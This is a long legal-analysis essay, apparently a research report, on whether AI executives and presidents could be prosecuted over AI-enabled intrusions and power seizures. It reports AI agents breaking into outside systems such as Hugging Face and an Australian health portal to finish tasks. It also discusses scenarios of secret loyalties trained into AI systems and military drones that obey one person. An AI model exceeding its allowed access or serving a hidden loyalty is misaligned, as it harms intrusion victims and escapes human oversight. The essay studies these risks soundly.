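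The timing also helps the executives. OpenAI learned of the attack well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *L'Alabama ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI après le piratage de Hugging Face*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI detected the Australian intrusion in August, so that intrusion could not have served as a warning in July.

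Carelessness would not be enough for a conviction, because in 1986 Congress changed the mental element of the offence from "knowingly" to "intentionally" to exclude people who enter a system by mistake or through negligence. According to ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the intrusion "completely foreseeable" and accused OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a defective environment. Even if he proved this, he would have shown recklessness, which can support a civil claim but not a conviction for intentional access.

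A prosecutor would have a better case over any later intrusion. Suppose an executive read reports of several escapes, understood that agents were breaking into outside systems to finish their tasks, and approved another test with the same defects because she wanted the results. The prosecutor could argue that she had accepted the break-ins as a means of getting those results, but would still have to prove what she personally had read, and when, since a report can circulate widely in a company without reaching its chief executive. Prosecutors may find it easier to prove a cover-up. Lying to federal investigators can bring up to five years in prison, and destroying records to obstruct them up to twenty.

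Victims can also sue under the federal statute, but Congress barred claims over negligent software design. Boursorama's *Incident OpenAI* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive argued that companies should be open to legal action for such intrusions. But his company chose not to go to court, according to ABC Color.

A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-crime law. According to Le Fil IA's *« Une IA l'a fait » ne tient pas comme défense* (2026), it argues that OpenAI cannot defend itself by blaming an AI. That may well be right, but the civil part of the law protects the owner or lessee of the computer or data, and the nonprofit is neither, so OpenAI will probably contest its right to sue.

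### Who is investigating, and whom they have named

No prosecutor has publicly charged OpenAI or any of its executives with a crime over the intrusions. The official proceedings that name an executive began earlier and concern other conduct.

| Authority | Proceeding | Subject | Executive named | Latest publicly known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Criminal investigation, April 2026 | OpenAI and ChatGPT | None | Criminal subpoenas announced, no charges |
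| Florida | Civil suit, June 2026 | Safety and marketing of ChatGPT | Sam Altman, as defendant | Back in state court, injunction requested |
| Alabama | Subpoena, August 2026 | Hugging Face intrusion | None as recipient | Under investigation |
| Australia | Taskforce, September 2026 | Medicare portal | None | Considering whether to involve police |
| Federal Trade Commission | Civil subpoenas, October 2026 | Safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic | None | Collecting documents |
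| Delaware | Subpoena, reported November 2026 | OpenAI after the intrusion | None | Under investigation |
| California | Civil suit, November 2026 | Hugging Face and other intrusions | None | Filed, allegations untested |
| France | Criminal investigation, widened May 2026 | X and its chatbot, Grok | Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino | Prosecutors have sought charges |

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone furthest against an individual. His ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and he wants Altman held personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct", according to International Business Times Australia's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The case against Altman depends heavily on what he knew. According to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*, Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI's own documents had contained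 warnings since at least 2023 that its model could coach people in committing crimes, and that Altman overruled the safety staff. A civil court does not need proof beyond reasonable doubt, so evidence too weak for a conviction could still cost Altman money. OpenAI denies responsibility for the violence that Florida links to ChatGPT.

The suit has moved slowly. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that a federal judge returned it to Florida's courts in September, after more than three months. Uthmeier then asked for an order to halt OpenAI's model development, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* (Hindustan Times) describes the request more narrowly, as a temporary ban on developing new models without safety guardrails. Such an order could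 stop a dangerous project within weeks, but no court is known to have granted it.

In April, Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI, along with subpoenas (Tampa Bay 28, *Florida AG announces criminal investigation into OpenAI at Tampa press conference*). He has not named any person in it. In September he proposed new criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*), which suggests that he does not expect existing law to cover every such case.

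Other states have directed their actions at the company. The Alabama Attorney General's Office named Altman in the headline *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), but it addressed its subpoena to OpenAI, under consumer-protection law. California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group for public nuisance and unfair competition. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state's lawyers say that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times, and they accuse it of obstructing their inquiries. SGGP reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

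Delaware's subpoena could matter more than its size suggests, because the state's oversight of the OpenAI Foundation gives it a way to reach the company's leadership that only California shares. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) notes that the subpoena came a year after the state approved OpenAI's restructuring.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deception of consumers, confirmed to CBS News that it had subpoenaed both companies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency plans to question their top executives, and that eight state attorneys general have filed a consumer-protection suit against OpenAI. The executives would be questioned as witnesses, not defendants, but their sworn testimony would put on record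 what they claim to have known, and a false answer could itself be a crime. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called the leadership's decisions "reckless" when he opened an inquiry, in which he can demand documents and embarrass people but cannot charge them.

Foreign governments have so far mostly asked questions about the intrusions. The EU's AI Office wants details from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Altman that OpenAI had not notified his government until 10 September. The notice was emailed to a public mailbox. The Australian taskforce must decide whether anyone committed a crime, and it will face the same problem of establishing intent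 as an American prosecutor.

The French case involves an AI executive but is unrelated to the intrusions. Paris prosecutors are investigating whether Musk, Yaccarino (the former chief executive of X) and their companies were complicit in distributing child sexual abuse images and sexual deepfakes, among other offences. Musk and Yaccarino ignored a summons to a voluntary interview in April, according to WTOP News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* (2026). In May the prosecutors requested another summons and, if necessary, a warrant equivalent to an indictment. The US Department of Justice has reportedly declined to cooperate, according to Biometric Update's *French prosecutors open probe into X, xAI over deepfakes*. Without American help, French police would have to wait until Musk travelled. They arrested Pavel Durov, the chief executive of the messaging service Telegram,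 this way in August 2024, when his plane landed near Paris.

### Treason, rebellion and seditious conspiracy

None of these investigations concerns an attempt to take power. American law has three old offences that cover such an attempt, all written with human armies in mind.

Only someone who owes allegiance to the United States can commit treason, and every citizen does. The defendant must either wage war against the country or help its enemies, and must intend to betray it. Courts understand "enemies" as foreign powers at war with the United States, so an executive acting for herself could commit treason only by waging war. In 1807 Chief Justice John Marshall held that waging war requires men to actually assemble for that purpose, and that a plan alone is not treason. The penalty ranges from five years in prison to death.

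An executive whose robots stormed the Capitol would have waged war in any ordinary sense, but her lawyers could argue against a treason charge by pointing out that no men had assembled. They could also cite the Constitution's requirement of two witnesses to the same overt act or a confession in open court. If the executive was alone in a room when she gave her orders to AI systems, there might be no witness, even with a perfect electronic record.

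The offence of rebellion or insurrection covers anyone who incites, assists or engages in an uprising against the authority of the United States. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, and a conviction bars the person from federal office. The statute applies to "whoever" does this, so its wording requires no accomplice, but it does not define insurrection. In a 2023 case about Donald Trump's place on the ballot, Colorado's Supreme Court said that any definition would include a public and concerted use of force by a group of people. The court left open whether anything less could qualify, and the US Supreme Court reversed the ruling on other grounds. Prosecutors have hardly used the criminal statute since the Civil War, so a judge would have little guidance on whether one person with a fleet of drones could commit insurrection.

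Seditious conspiracy is the most usable of the three, because it allows arrests before any violence. It requires two or more people to agree to use force for an end such as overthrowing the government, opposing its authority, obstructing federal law or seizing federal property. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. In November 2022 a jury convicted Stewart Rhodes, the founder of the Oath Keepers militia, of seditious conspiracy over the attack on the Capitol, and a judge later sentenced him to 18 years.

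All of these offences involve force or war. An executive could gain control of much of the state without either, by using AI to blackmail legislators, flood an election with lies or run the civil service through systems that secretly obeyed her. Prosecutors would then have to use the statutes on extortion, fraud and computer crime. Remotely disabling an army's weapons is also much less clearly "force" than shooting at soldiers is.

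### Can one person conspire with machines?

Under current federal law, an executive almost certainly cannot be convicted of conspiring with an AI system alone. The general definition of "person" in federal statutes covers companies as well as individuals, but nothing in it covers software. Federal courts also require a real agreement. In 1965 an appeals court held that a defendant whose only partner is a government informant has not joined a conspiracy, because the informant never intended to carry out the plan.

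A 1990 ruling by another federal appeals court, in *United States v. Stevens*, is closer to the AI case. The government had accused a man of conspiring with companies that he owned and ran by himself. The court reversed his conspiracy conviction because, although a company may be a legal person, no other human mind was involved. The same reasoning should prevent a prosecutor from naming an AI company as its chief executive's co-conspirator if no other human at the company took part.

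Davidson and colleagues describe a chief executive who has secret loyalties built into new AI systems "without any humans knowing". Conspiracy requires at least two people, so once AI has replaced the staff, prosecutors can no longer use the charge that would best allow an early arrest.

The gap closes as soon as one other human knowingly joins, such as an engineer who agrees to falsify the test results or a general who agrees to hold back his troops. A lone executive could still commit many other crimes, including hacking a military network, destroying government property and killing officials. The provision on wilfully causing an act would probably cover her use of AI to commit them. Some of these statutes also punish attempts, but an attempt requires a substantial step towards the crime, and years of quiet preparation might not include one.

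Not every country requires an accomplice. In Germany, a person acting alone can commit high treason by undertaking to change the constitutional order by force or the threat of it. Preparing a specific plan to do so is a separate offence, which also requires no accomplice and carries one to ten years in prison. These laws mostly do not reach the leading American companies, but they show that a legislature can write an early-stage offence that covers a single plotter.

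### Whether a secret loyalty is illegal

Davidson and colleagues say that inserting a secret loyalty may be legal. In the scenario they are discussing, a leading company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want it to have ethical limits, but management persuades them that these would hurt productivity. The system will therefore carry out instructions that are "unethical but not illegal".

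No American statute specifically forbids training a model to favour one person. Whether the act is legal depends mostly on what the executive does with the model afterwards. If she sells it as neutral, she probably commits wire fraud, the use of electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception, which carries up to 20 years in prison. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not prove that a buyer lost money, as long as a significant lie induced the purchase. An army that paid a fair price for good robots would still be a victim of fraud if the seller had lied to hide their loyalty to one person.

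If the buyer were in the armed forces, another offence would apply. Under federal law, anyone who wilfully makes defective national-defence material with intent to obstruct the national defence faces up to ten years in prison. The law defines such material broadly, although Congress had shells and ships in mind, and a robot that turns on its own government would surely count as defective. A hidden instruction that corrupts a customer's computer might also violate the ban on damaging computers with code.

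These offences depend on a buyer or a victim. If the executive keeps the model inside the company and uses it only to design its successors, she has sold nothing and used only her employer's computers. She may have betrayed the shareholders and deceived her board, but a prosecutor would struggle to find a federal crime unless she had also lied to investors or officials. Prosecutors therefore have the fewest charges available at the beginning, when stopping her would be easiest.

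A specific ban would deter executives and also make secret loyalties harder to insert. In the scenario, the AI engineers obey all legal instructions and refuse illegal ones. If Congress made it a crime to insert a secret loyalty, the systems should refuse the order, and the executive would have to retrain them first or find a human willing to help. Davidson and colleagues want companies to adopt rules under which research systems refuse to insert secret loyalties, regardless of the law. A company rule is quicker to write than a statute, but the executive may have the authority to change it.

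### Frontier AI laws

Legislators have begun to regulate the most advanced AI directly, so far through fines on companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Only the attorney general can enforce its penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

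The EU's maximum fine is much larger. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since August 2026 it can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Neither measure would stop a company in California from using the model internally.

None of the three laws provides for jailing or fining an executive for the company's violation, and none directly addresses secret loyalties. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, but a model that obeys the developer's chief executive is not obviously doing that. A false public statement about such a model might break the California law, in which case the company would pay the fine.

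The Department of Justice, state prosecutors and foreign prosecutors can charge an AI executive, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can bring civil cases. Police can arrest her within a day if they have strong evidence of a crime, but investigations of large companies usually take months or years. She can face up to ten years in prison for taking part in a cartel, up to 20 for fraud or seditious conspiracy, and the death penalty for treason, while violations of the frontier AI laws carry only fines for her company. She can contest a prosecution but has no authority to end it. A president could pardon her for federal crimes but not for state ones.

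## What a head of state is immune from

The criminal statutes that could apply to an AI executive also apply to an American president, but a president can claim immunity, which can end the case before a jury hears any evidence. The Supreme Court derived this immunity, which the Constitution does not mention, from the separation of powers, first in suits for damages and much later in a criminal case.

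### Civil suits

The U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) that a president never owes damages for acts within the "outer perimeter" of his official duties, even after he leaves office. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force cost analyst, had lost his job in 1970 after telling a congressional committee that a transport aircraft would cost $2 billion more than planned. He sued Richard Nixon, claiming that the president had approved the dismissal in revenge.

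Fitzgerald argued that a dismissal forbidden by statute could not be an official act. According to *The President's Absolute Immunity for Unlawfully Firing a Subordinate* in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the majority replied that this rule would let plaintiffs put a president on trial merely by alleging that he broke the law, and would require judges to examine his motives. An act can therefore be both illegal and official, and much of the later law depends on this idea.

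The U.S. Supreme Court majority thought that other checks would restrain a president, including impeachment, press scrutiny, congressional oversight, and the president's own wish to win re-election, keep his prestige and be well remembered. A successful self-coup would disable most of these checks.

A president's aides have less protection. In a companion case about two of Nixon's advisers, the U.S. Supreme Court gave most aides only qualified immunity. They lose it if they violate a right so clearly established that a reasonable official would have known of it.

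A president's private conduct has no such protection. Paula Jones, a former Arkansas state employee, sued Bill Clinton in 1994 over sexual harassment that she said took place while he was governor. Clinton asked the courts to delay the case until he left office, but the Supreme Court unanimously refused in *Clinton v. Jones* (1997). His false testimony in Jones's lawsuit helped lead to his impeachment in 1998.

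### Indicting a sitting president

A head of state can have two kinds of immunity in criminal cases, and an American president has some of each. Personal immunity covers everything an office-holder does but ends when they leave office, while official-act immunity continues afterwards but covers only acts done in an official capacity.

The personal immunity comes from Justice Department lawyers, who concluded in 1973, during the Watergate scandal, that prosecutors could indict any federal civil officer except the president. They reaffirmed this view in 2000 in *A Sitting President's Amenability to Indictment and Criminal Prosecution*, on the ground that a prosecution would undermine the executive branch's ability to do its work. The department's prosecutors follow the opinion, so special counsel Jack Smith dropped both federal criminal cases he had brought against Donald Trump after Trump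 won the 2024 election.

Lawyers dispute whether the opinion is right. The staff of Kenneth Starr, who investigated Clinton, argued in a memo that prosecutors may indict a sitting president, and the National Archives released the memo two decades later (Jurecic, 2017, *Starr Office Memo Argues that a Sitting President May Be Indicted*). According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the government has addressed the question six times, but these do not add up to a clear or long-standing policy. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

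The opinion does not bind state prosecutors, but they have not brought a sitting president to trial either. In November 2025 the prosecutor who had inherited Georgia's election-interference case against Trump dropped it, partly because he saw no realistic prospect of making a sitting president stand trial there.

If prosecutors wait for a president to leave office, the deadline for bringing charges may pass. They have five years to charge most federal crimes, and a president can serve for eight. The Justice Department's lawyers suggested in 2000 that Congress could pause this time limit during a presidency, but Congress has passed no general law doing so.

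### Criminal immunity after leaving office

In August 2023 a grand jury indicted Trump on four counts over his attempt to overturn the 2020 election. He claimed immunity, and six U.S. Supreme Court justices largely agreed with him in *Trump v. United States* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts divided a president's conduct into three classes.

A former president has absolute immunity for using his core powers, which the Constitution gives to the president alone. Congress cannot make their use a crime, and courts cannot examine it. Roberts's examples were pardoning offenders, dismissing executive officers and recognising foreign governments. He also included the power to decide whom to investigate and prosecute. Trump therefore could not face charges for pressing the Justice Department to pursue claims of election fraud, even if the investigations he wanted were shams.

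For other official acts, a former president has at least presumptive immunity. Prosecutors can overcome it only by showing that the charge would pose no "dangers of intrusion on the authority and functions of the Executive Branch". Trump's pressure on his vice-president, Mike Pence, to reject electoral votes fell into this category. The majority left open whether this immunity is also absolute.

A president has no immunity for unofficial acts. But courts may not consider his motives when they decide whether an act was official, and they may not call an act unofficial merely because it allegedly broke a law that applies to everyone. An act counts as official unless it was "manifestly or palpably" beyond his authority.

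The ruling also limits the evidence at a trial for unofficial acts. Prosecutors may use the public record to show that a president performed an official act, but they may not use his private records or his advisers' testimony to probe it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined most of the opinion, rejected this limit. She argued that the jury in a bribery case has to hear about both the bribe and the official favour it bought.

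A former president can also appeal the question of immunity before trial, whereas most defendants must wait until after a conviction to appeal. Trump's case went from a trial court to the Supreme Court and back over his immunity claim, and it ended before trial because he won the 2024 election.

### The coup hypothetical

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that a president would now be immune from prosecution for acts such as ordering the Navy's SEAL Team 6 to assassinate a rival or organizing a military coup to stay in power.

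Trump's own lawyer, D. John Sauer, gave her some support at the oral argument. When Justice Elena Kagan asked him whether ordering the military to stage a coup would be an official act, he said it could well be. He also argued that prosecutors could bring such a case only after the Senate had convicted the president. The Court rejected that condition, so a president who conceals a crime until his term ends can still face trial if the crime was unofficial.

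Roberts accused the dissenters of "fear mongering on the basis of extreme hypotheticals". He thought it more likely that each new president would prosecute the last, until none dared to act boldly. He pointed out that almost every president is accused of failing to enforce some law, and that a hostile prosecutor could charge such a failure as a conspiracy.

This is a reasonable worry about ordinary politics, but it does not answer the hypothetical, because Roberts did not say that prosecutors could charge a president who organised a coup. Sotomayor's answer also seems too confident, because Roberts reaffirmed that courts may find that a president claimed a power he did not have, as they did in 1952 after Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote more cautiously that a president who tried to stage a coup would have "a fair shot" at immunity, which is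 closer to what the majority wrote.

### An order for personal obedience

Suppose a president signs a secret order directing the secretary of defense to have the AI system that controls the army's drones accept commands only from the president, and carry them out even if a court has forbidden them. The secretary passes the order on, and a contractor's engineers change the system. Three years later, a new administration finds the order and charges the former president with conspiring to obstruct the lawful functions of government.

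The president's lawyers would first claim that he was exercising a core constitutional power. The Constitution makes him commander in chief, they would say, so nobody else may decide who controls the army's weapons. If the judge agrees, the case is over, even if the president was plainly preparing to stay in office by force.

The prosecutor would reply that Congress shares power over the armed forces. The Constitution lets it raise armies and make rules for their "government and regulation". Software that decides whose commands a weapon accepts looks more like a matter for such rules than a battlefield decision. Roberts listed command of the armed forces among the president's duties but not among his examples of exclusive powers. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a president may not disregard limits that Congress has properly set under its own war powers.

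Government lawyers have sometimes gone much further. In 2002 the Justice Department advised that Congress could not restrict the president's interrogation of enemy prisoners. It withdrew that advice two years later, but a president can usually find lawyers who will write something similar. The prosecutor would be in a much stronger position if Congress had already banned making military AI loyal to one person, but it has not.

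If command of the system is not a core power, the order is probably still an official act, since giving orders to the secretary of defense is an ordinary part of the job. The prosecutor would have to show that a trial would not intrude on the presidency. She could argue that no president needs weapons that ignore the courts. The defence would answer that a president may have only minutes to respond to an attack and should not have to worry about what a jury will think of his chain of command. Courts have hardly any precedent to settle this.

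The prosecutor's remaining argument is that the order was so far outside presidential authority that it was unofficial. She cannot use the president's motive to prove this, so she has to rely on the order's wording. The clause about ignoring courts would help her, but an order to obey "the President" otherwise resembles the ordinary chain of command. An order to obey a named man, including after his term expires, has no lawful equivalent, because his authority ends at noon on 20 January. A careful president would therefore name the office instead of himself and conceal any plan to stay in it after his term.

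He might also bypass the secretary of defense and privately ask the head of an AI company to hide the loyalty in the system, in return for protection from regulators. This looks much more like unofficial conduct. Barrett thought that Trump's alleged effort to organise false slates of electors was private because presidents have no role in choosing electors. The comparison is imperfect because presidents do have a role in buying weapons.

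Proving the private bargain would still be hard. The prosecutor could show what the president had offered and accepted, but if he had also issued an official order, she could not ask the secretary what the president had said about it. She could cite the public record of the order, but there would be no such record if the order was secret.

If the president had dismissed an earlier secretary for refusing to help, he would have absolute immunity for the dismissal. Jackson pressed this point with an extreme case, writing that a president may remove an attorney general, but the question is whether he may do it by poisoning him.

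### Who below the president remains liable

The president's immunity does not extend to the people who carry out his orders. Prosecutors could charge the secretary of defense, the generals, the contractor's engineers and the head of the AI company while the president was still in office, unless he had pardoned them. Any of them who knew what the order was for could be guilty of conspiracy.

These defendants could argue they had relied on a lawful order. American military law rejects that defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known the order was illegal. A soldier told to fire on a peaceful crowd should know this, but an engineer told to change which credentials a drone accepts might honestly think it was a security measure.

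The liability of subordinates is probably the most useful legal check on a president, because he cannot seize power alone and his immunity does not cover the people who help him. An officer who helps has to consider that he could be prosecuted if the attempt fails. This check would not survive the automation that Davidson and colleagues expect, because drones cannot be punished, and only the few people who made the original change would still have a reason to fear prosecution.

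### How courts have applied the ruling

No court has yet decided a criminal charge based on a president's official acts under the new rules. The best guide to which acts judges will treat as immune is a civil case over the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, sued Trump that February under an 1860s statute against conspiring to use force, intimidation or threats to stop federal officials from doing their duties. In an interview with Tao (2026) in *The Rule of Law*, his lawyer, Joseph Sellers, described the law as rarely used but wholly applicable.

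On 31 March 2026 Judge Amit Mehta, who had also decided the Google search case, ruled that Trump's speech on 6 January 2021 urging supporters to "fight like hell" was not an official act. He ruled that Trump's Rose Garden remarks during the riot and his dealings with the Justice Department were official, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump isn't immune from civil claims his Jan. 6 rally speech incited* (2026). Trump can still claim immunity again at trial. Law&Crime's *Trump can be sued for 'inciting words' during Jan. 6* reports that the Justice Department had tried to make the government the defendant instead of Trump, which would have ended the suit.

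In July, Mehta declined to reverse his ruling that a tweet Trump sent during the riot was immune, but let an appeals court consider it, according to Raw Story's *Trump immunity in question after judge finds tweet 'poured gasoline'* (2026). Law360's *DOJ Says Trump's Jan. 6 Speech Was An Official Act* reported that the Justice Department told that court in September that the speech was also an official act, and that urging on the protesters was among the presidency's "most important functions". The appeals court has not publicly ruled, and more than five years after Thompson sued, the parties are still arguing over which acts a jury may judge.

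Mehta's distinctions are discouraging for the prosecutor in the drone example. He found that Trump was speaking as a candidate at the rally but acting as president when he dealt with Justice Department officials. An order to the secretary of defense resembles those dealings more than it resembles a rally.

The New York case concerns evidence. In May 2024 a jury convicted Trump of 34 counts of falsifying business records to hide a payment to the adult-film actress Stormy Daniels, and he was later sentenced to no punishment. The trial judge, Juan Merchan, upheld the verdict after the Supreme Court's ruling because the crimes were "decidedly unofficial", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *As Trump lawsuits unravel, hush money conviction is an exception* (2024). Trump's lawyers argue that jurors should not have heard about his conversations in the Oval Office.

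Trump has also tried to move the case to federal court. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused for the third time in August 2026, writing that a cover-up of an affair could not be an official act (CBS News, *Judge again rejects Trump's bid to erase his New York hush money*). On 23 November, a federal appeals court found that Hellerstein had wrongly treated a conviction as an absolute bar to moving a case, and had wrongly found that Trump lacked a good reason for asking late (ABC Audio, *Trump granted new chance to potentially erase his hush money case*, 2026).

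The appeals court did not decide whether Trump is immune. It told the lower court to rule promptly and asked the state courts to halt his ordinary appeal in the meantime, according to WFTV's *Federal appeals court gives President Donald Trump a path*. His conviction stands for now. The case shows how much an immunity claim can delay even a prosecution over hush money, which has little to do with governing.

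### Impeachment, elections and injunctions

Immunity from prosecution does not stop Congress from removing a president. The House of Representatives can impeach by a simple majority, and the Senate then holds a trial, where conviction requires two thirds of the senators present. Conviction automatically removes the president, but disqualification from future office requires a further vote, which needs only a majority.

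The House has impeached three presidents: Andrew Johnson in 1868, Clinton in 1998 and Trump in both 2019 and 2021. The Senate has never convicted a president, though Johnson avoided conviction by only one vote. In 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Trump over the attack on the Capitol, ten fewer than needed. Nixon resigned in August 1974, when it was clear he would lose, so the impeachment process can force a president out without a conviction.

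Congress could impeach and convict a president in a single day, since nothing in the Constitution prevents it. The House impeached Trump a week after the attack on the Capitol, but the Senate did not vote until a month later, when he had already left office. The obstacle is political, because 34 senators can keep a president in office whatever the evidence. Senators from his own party might turn against him if he openly staged a coup, but a gradual self-coup like Venezuela's may not include any single act that would make them do so.

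The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can act faster still by declaring the president unable to do the job under the 25th Amendment. The vice-president then takes over immediately. If the president disputes this, he gets his powers back unless two thirds of each house vote against him, normally within 21 days. The drafters were thinking of illness. A president who sees the declaration coming can also dismiss cabinet members first.

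Voters can replace a U.S. president every four years, and nobody may be elected to the office more than twice. These limits are useful against a president who abuses power but intends to leave, while for one who intends to stay, they mainly set a deadline for acting to keep power.

Courts can block a policy while the president who ordered it remains immune. When Truman seized the steel mills on 8 April 1952, the companies sued his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer. Three weeks later, a judge ordered Sawyer to give the mills back, and the Supreme Court upheld the order on 2 June. Truman complied within hours. Judges almost never issue an injunction against a president personally, and they seldom need to, because they can issue it against the subordinates who carry out his policy.

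If only the president could control the drones, an injunction against the secretary of defense would do little, because the drones would keep flying even if the secretary fully complied. A court could order engineers to change the system back, but that would work only if someone still had access to the system.

### Other countries

Some constitutions protect leaders more than the American one while they are in office and less afterwards.

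| Country and office | Protection in office | Protection afterwards | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, president | No prosecution, investigation or civil suit | Permanent for official acts, none for others | Removal by two thirds of Parliament; the International Criminal Court |
| South Korea, president | No criminal charges | None | Insurrection and treason |
| Brazil, president | No trial unless two thirds of the lower house agree, and none for acts unrelated to the office | None | The Supreme Federal Court can try crimes connected with the office once the house agrees |
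| United Kingdom, prime minister | None from ordinary criminal law | None | What a prime minister says in Parliament remains protected |

South Korea's exception covers coups, the crime that matters most here, so prosecutors do not have to wait for an election or persuade a judge that a coup was not an official act. Investigators arrested President Yoon Suk Yeol in January 2025, six weeks after he declared martial law, while he was still formally in office. Parliament had already impeached him, which in South Korea suspends a president's powers before the trial.

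The exception may be less useful against a quiet seizure of power. Under South Korean law, insurrection requires a riot, which courts interpret broadly enough to include intimidation by troops. A president who gained control of the army's software without deploying anyone could argue that there was no riot, much as an American executive could argue that there was no force.

In Brazil, a third of the lower house can block the trial of a sitting president. A former president has no special immunity, and Jair Bolsonaro stood trial for an attempted coup after losing an election. France's rule is closer to the American one because it permanently protects official acts. However, France suspends the time limits on prosecution during a presidency, and the United States has no comparable statute.

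A British prime minister has the least protection of the four but may also need it least, because a prime minister with a reliable majority in Parliament can change most laws, including one that an opponent hopes to enforce.

### Foreign and international courts

A leader who is immune from prosecution at home is usually immune in foreign courts as well. In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued a warrant for Abdoulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over speeches that had allegedly incited people to kill Tutsis. In the *Arrest Warrant* judgment of February 2002, the International Court of Justice ordered Belgium to cancel the warrant. The judges held that a serving foreign minister has full immunity from other countries' criminal courts, even when accused of crimes against humanity. They said heads of state and heads of government have the same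 protection.

France's highest court upheld the rule in July 2025, when it cancelled a warrant for Bashar al-Assad over chemical attacks because he had been Syria's president when French judges issued it. The judges were free to issue another because he had since fallen from power.

Former heads of state have less immunity than sitting ones. British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, in London in October 1998 at Spain's request. In March 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by six votes to one that he had no immunity for torture committed after Britain, Spain and Chile had all joined the UN convention against it. The judges reasoned that states could not agree to punish official torture everywhere and still treat it as a protected official act. Pinochet spent 16 months in custody, mostly under house arrest, before the British government sent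 him home because of his health. It is doubtful that the same reasoning would apply to a coup carried out without torture.

A foreign government may also deny that someone is a head of state. American courts refused immunity to Manuel Noriega, whom US forces had captured in Panama, because the US government had never recognised him as Panama's leader. In January 2026, US forces seized Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, whom the US government had refused to recognise for years, and took him to New York to face drug charges. A leader who stages a self-coup could lose this recognition, although few countries could send an army to capture them.

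The International Criminal Court in The Hague recognises no immunity for leaders, even in office. Under Article 27 of the Rome Statute, its founding treaty, official position is neither a defence nor a bar to trial. But the court can try only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, so it probably could not try a president who took over his own country without mass violence.

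The International Criminal Court also has no police. South Africa let Omar al-Bashir, then Sudan's president, leave in 2015 despite warrants for his arrest. Mongolia hosted Vladimir Putin in September 2024, and Hungary hosted Benjamin Netanyahu in April 2025. All three host countries belonged to the court and had a duty to arrest the visiting leaders, as its judges later ruled in each case. The Philippines did hand over Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025, but he had left its presidency nearly three years earlier. The United States is not a member and has imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges, so an American president has little reason to fear it.

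An AI executive has none of these protections abroad, so Musk has no immunity to claim against the French prosecutors.

While an American president is in office, Congress can remove him, the vice-president and cabinet can suspend him, voters can replace him, and private plaintiffs can sue him over unofficial acts. The vice-president and cabinet can act within a day, courts can block his subordinates within weeks, and Congress could remove him within days but has never done so. He can lose his office, be barred from returning to it, and have to pay damages for unofficial conduct. Prison is a realistic threat only after he leaves office, and mainly for unofficial acts. He can avoid removal if 34 senators support him, and he can delay a trial for years by appealing on immunity. While in office, he also commands the federal prosecutors who would have to charge him.

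## Emergency powers and control over prosecutors

A president who wanted to seize power would have legal tools as well as legal protection. He gains some of these tools by declaring an emergency, and others come from his authority over investigators and prosecutors. An AI executive has nothing comparable, and a president can use several of these tools against her company.

### How a president declares an emergency

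The Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, so Congress has granted them by statute. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president signs a declaration, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. He does not need approval from Congress or a judge, and the act does not define an emergency. He must name the statutes he intends to use, because a declaration only activates powers that Congress has already granted in other laws.

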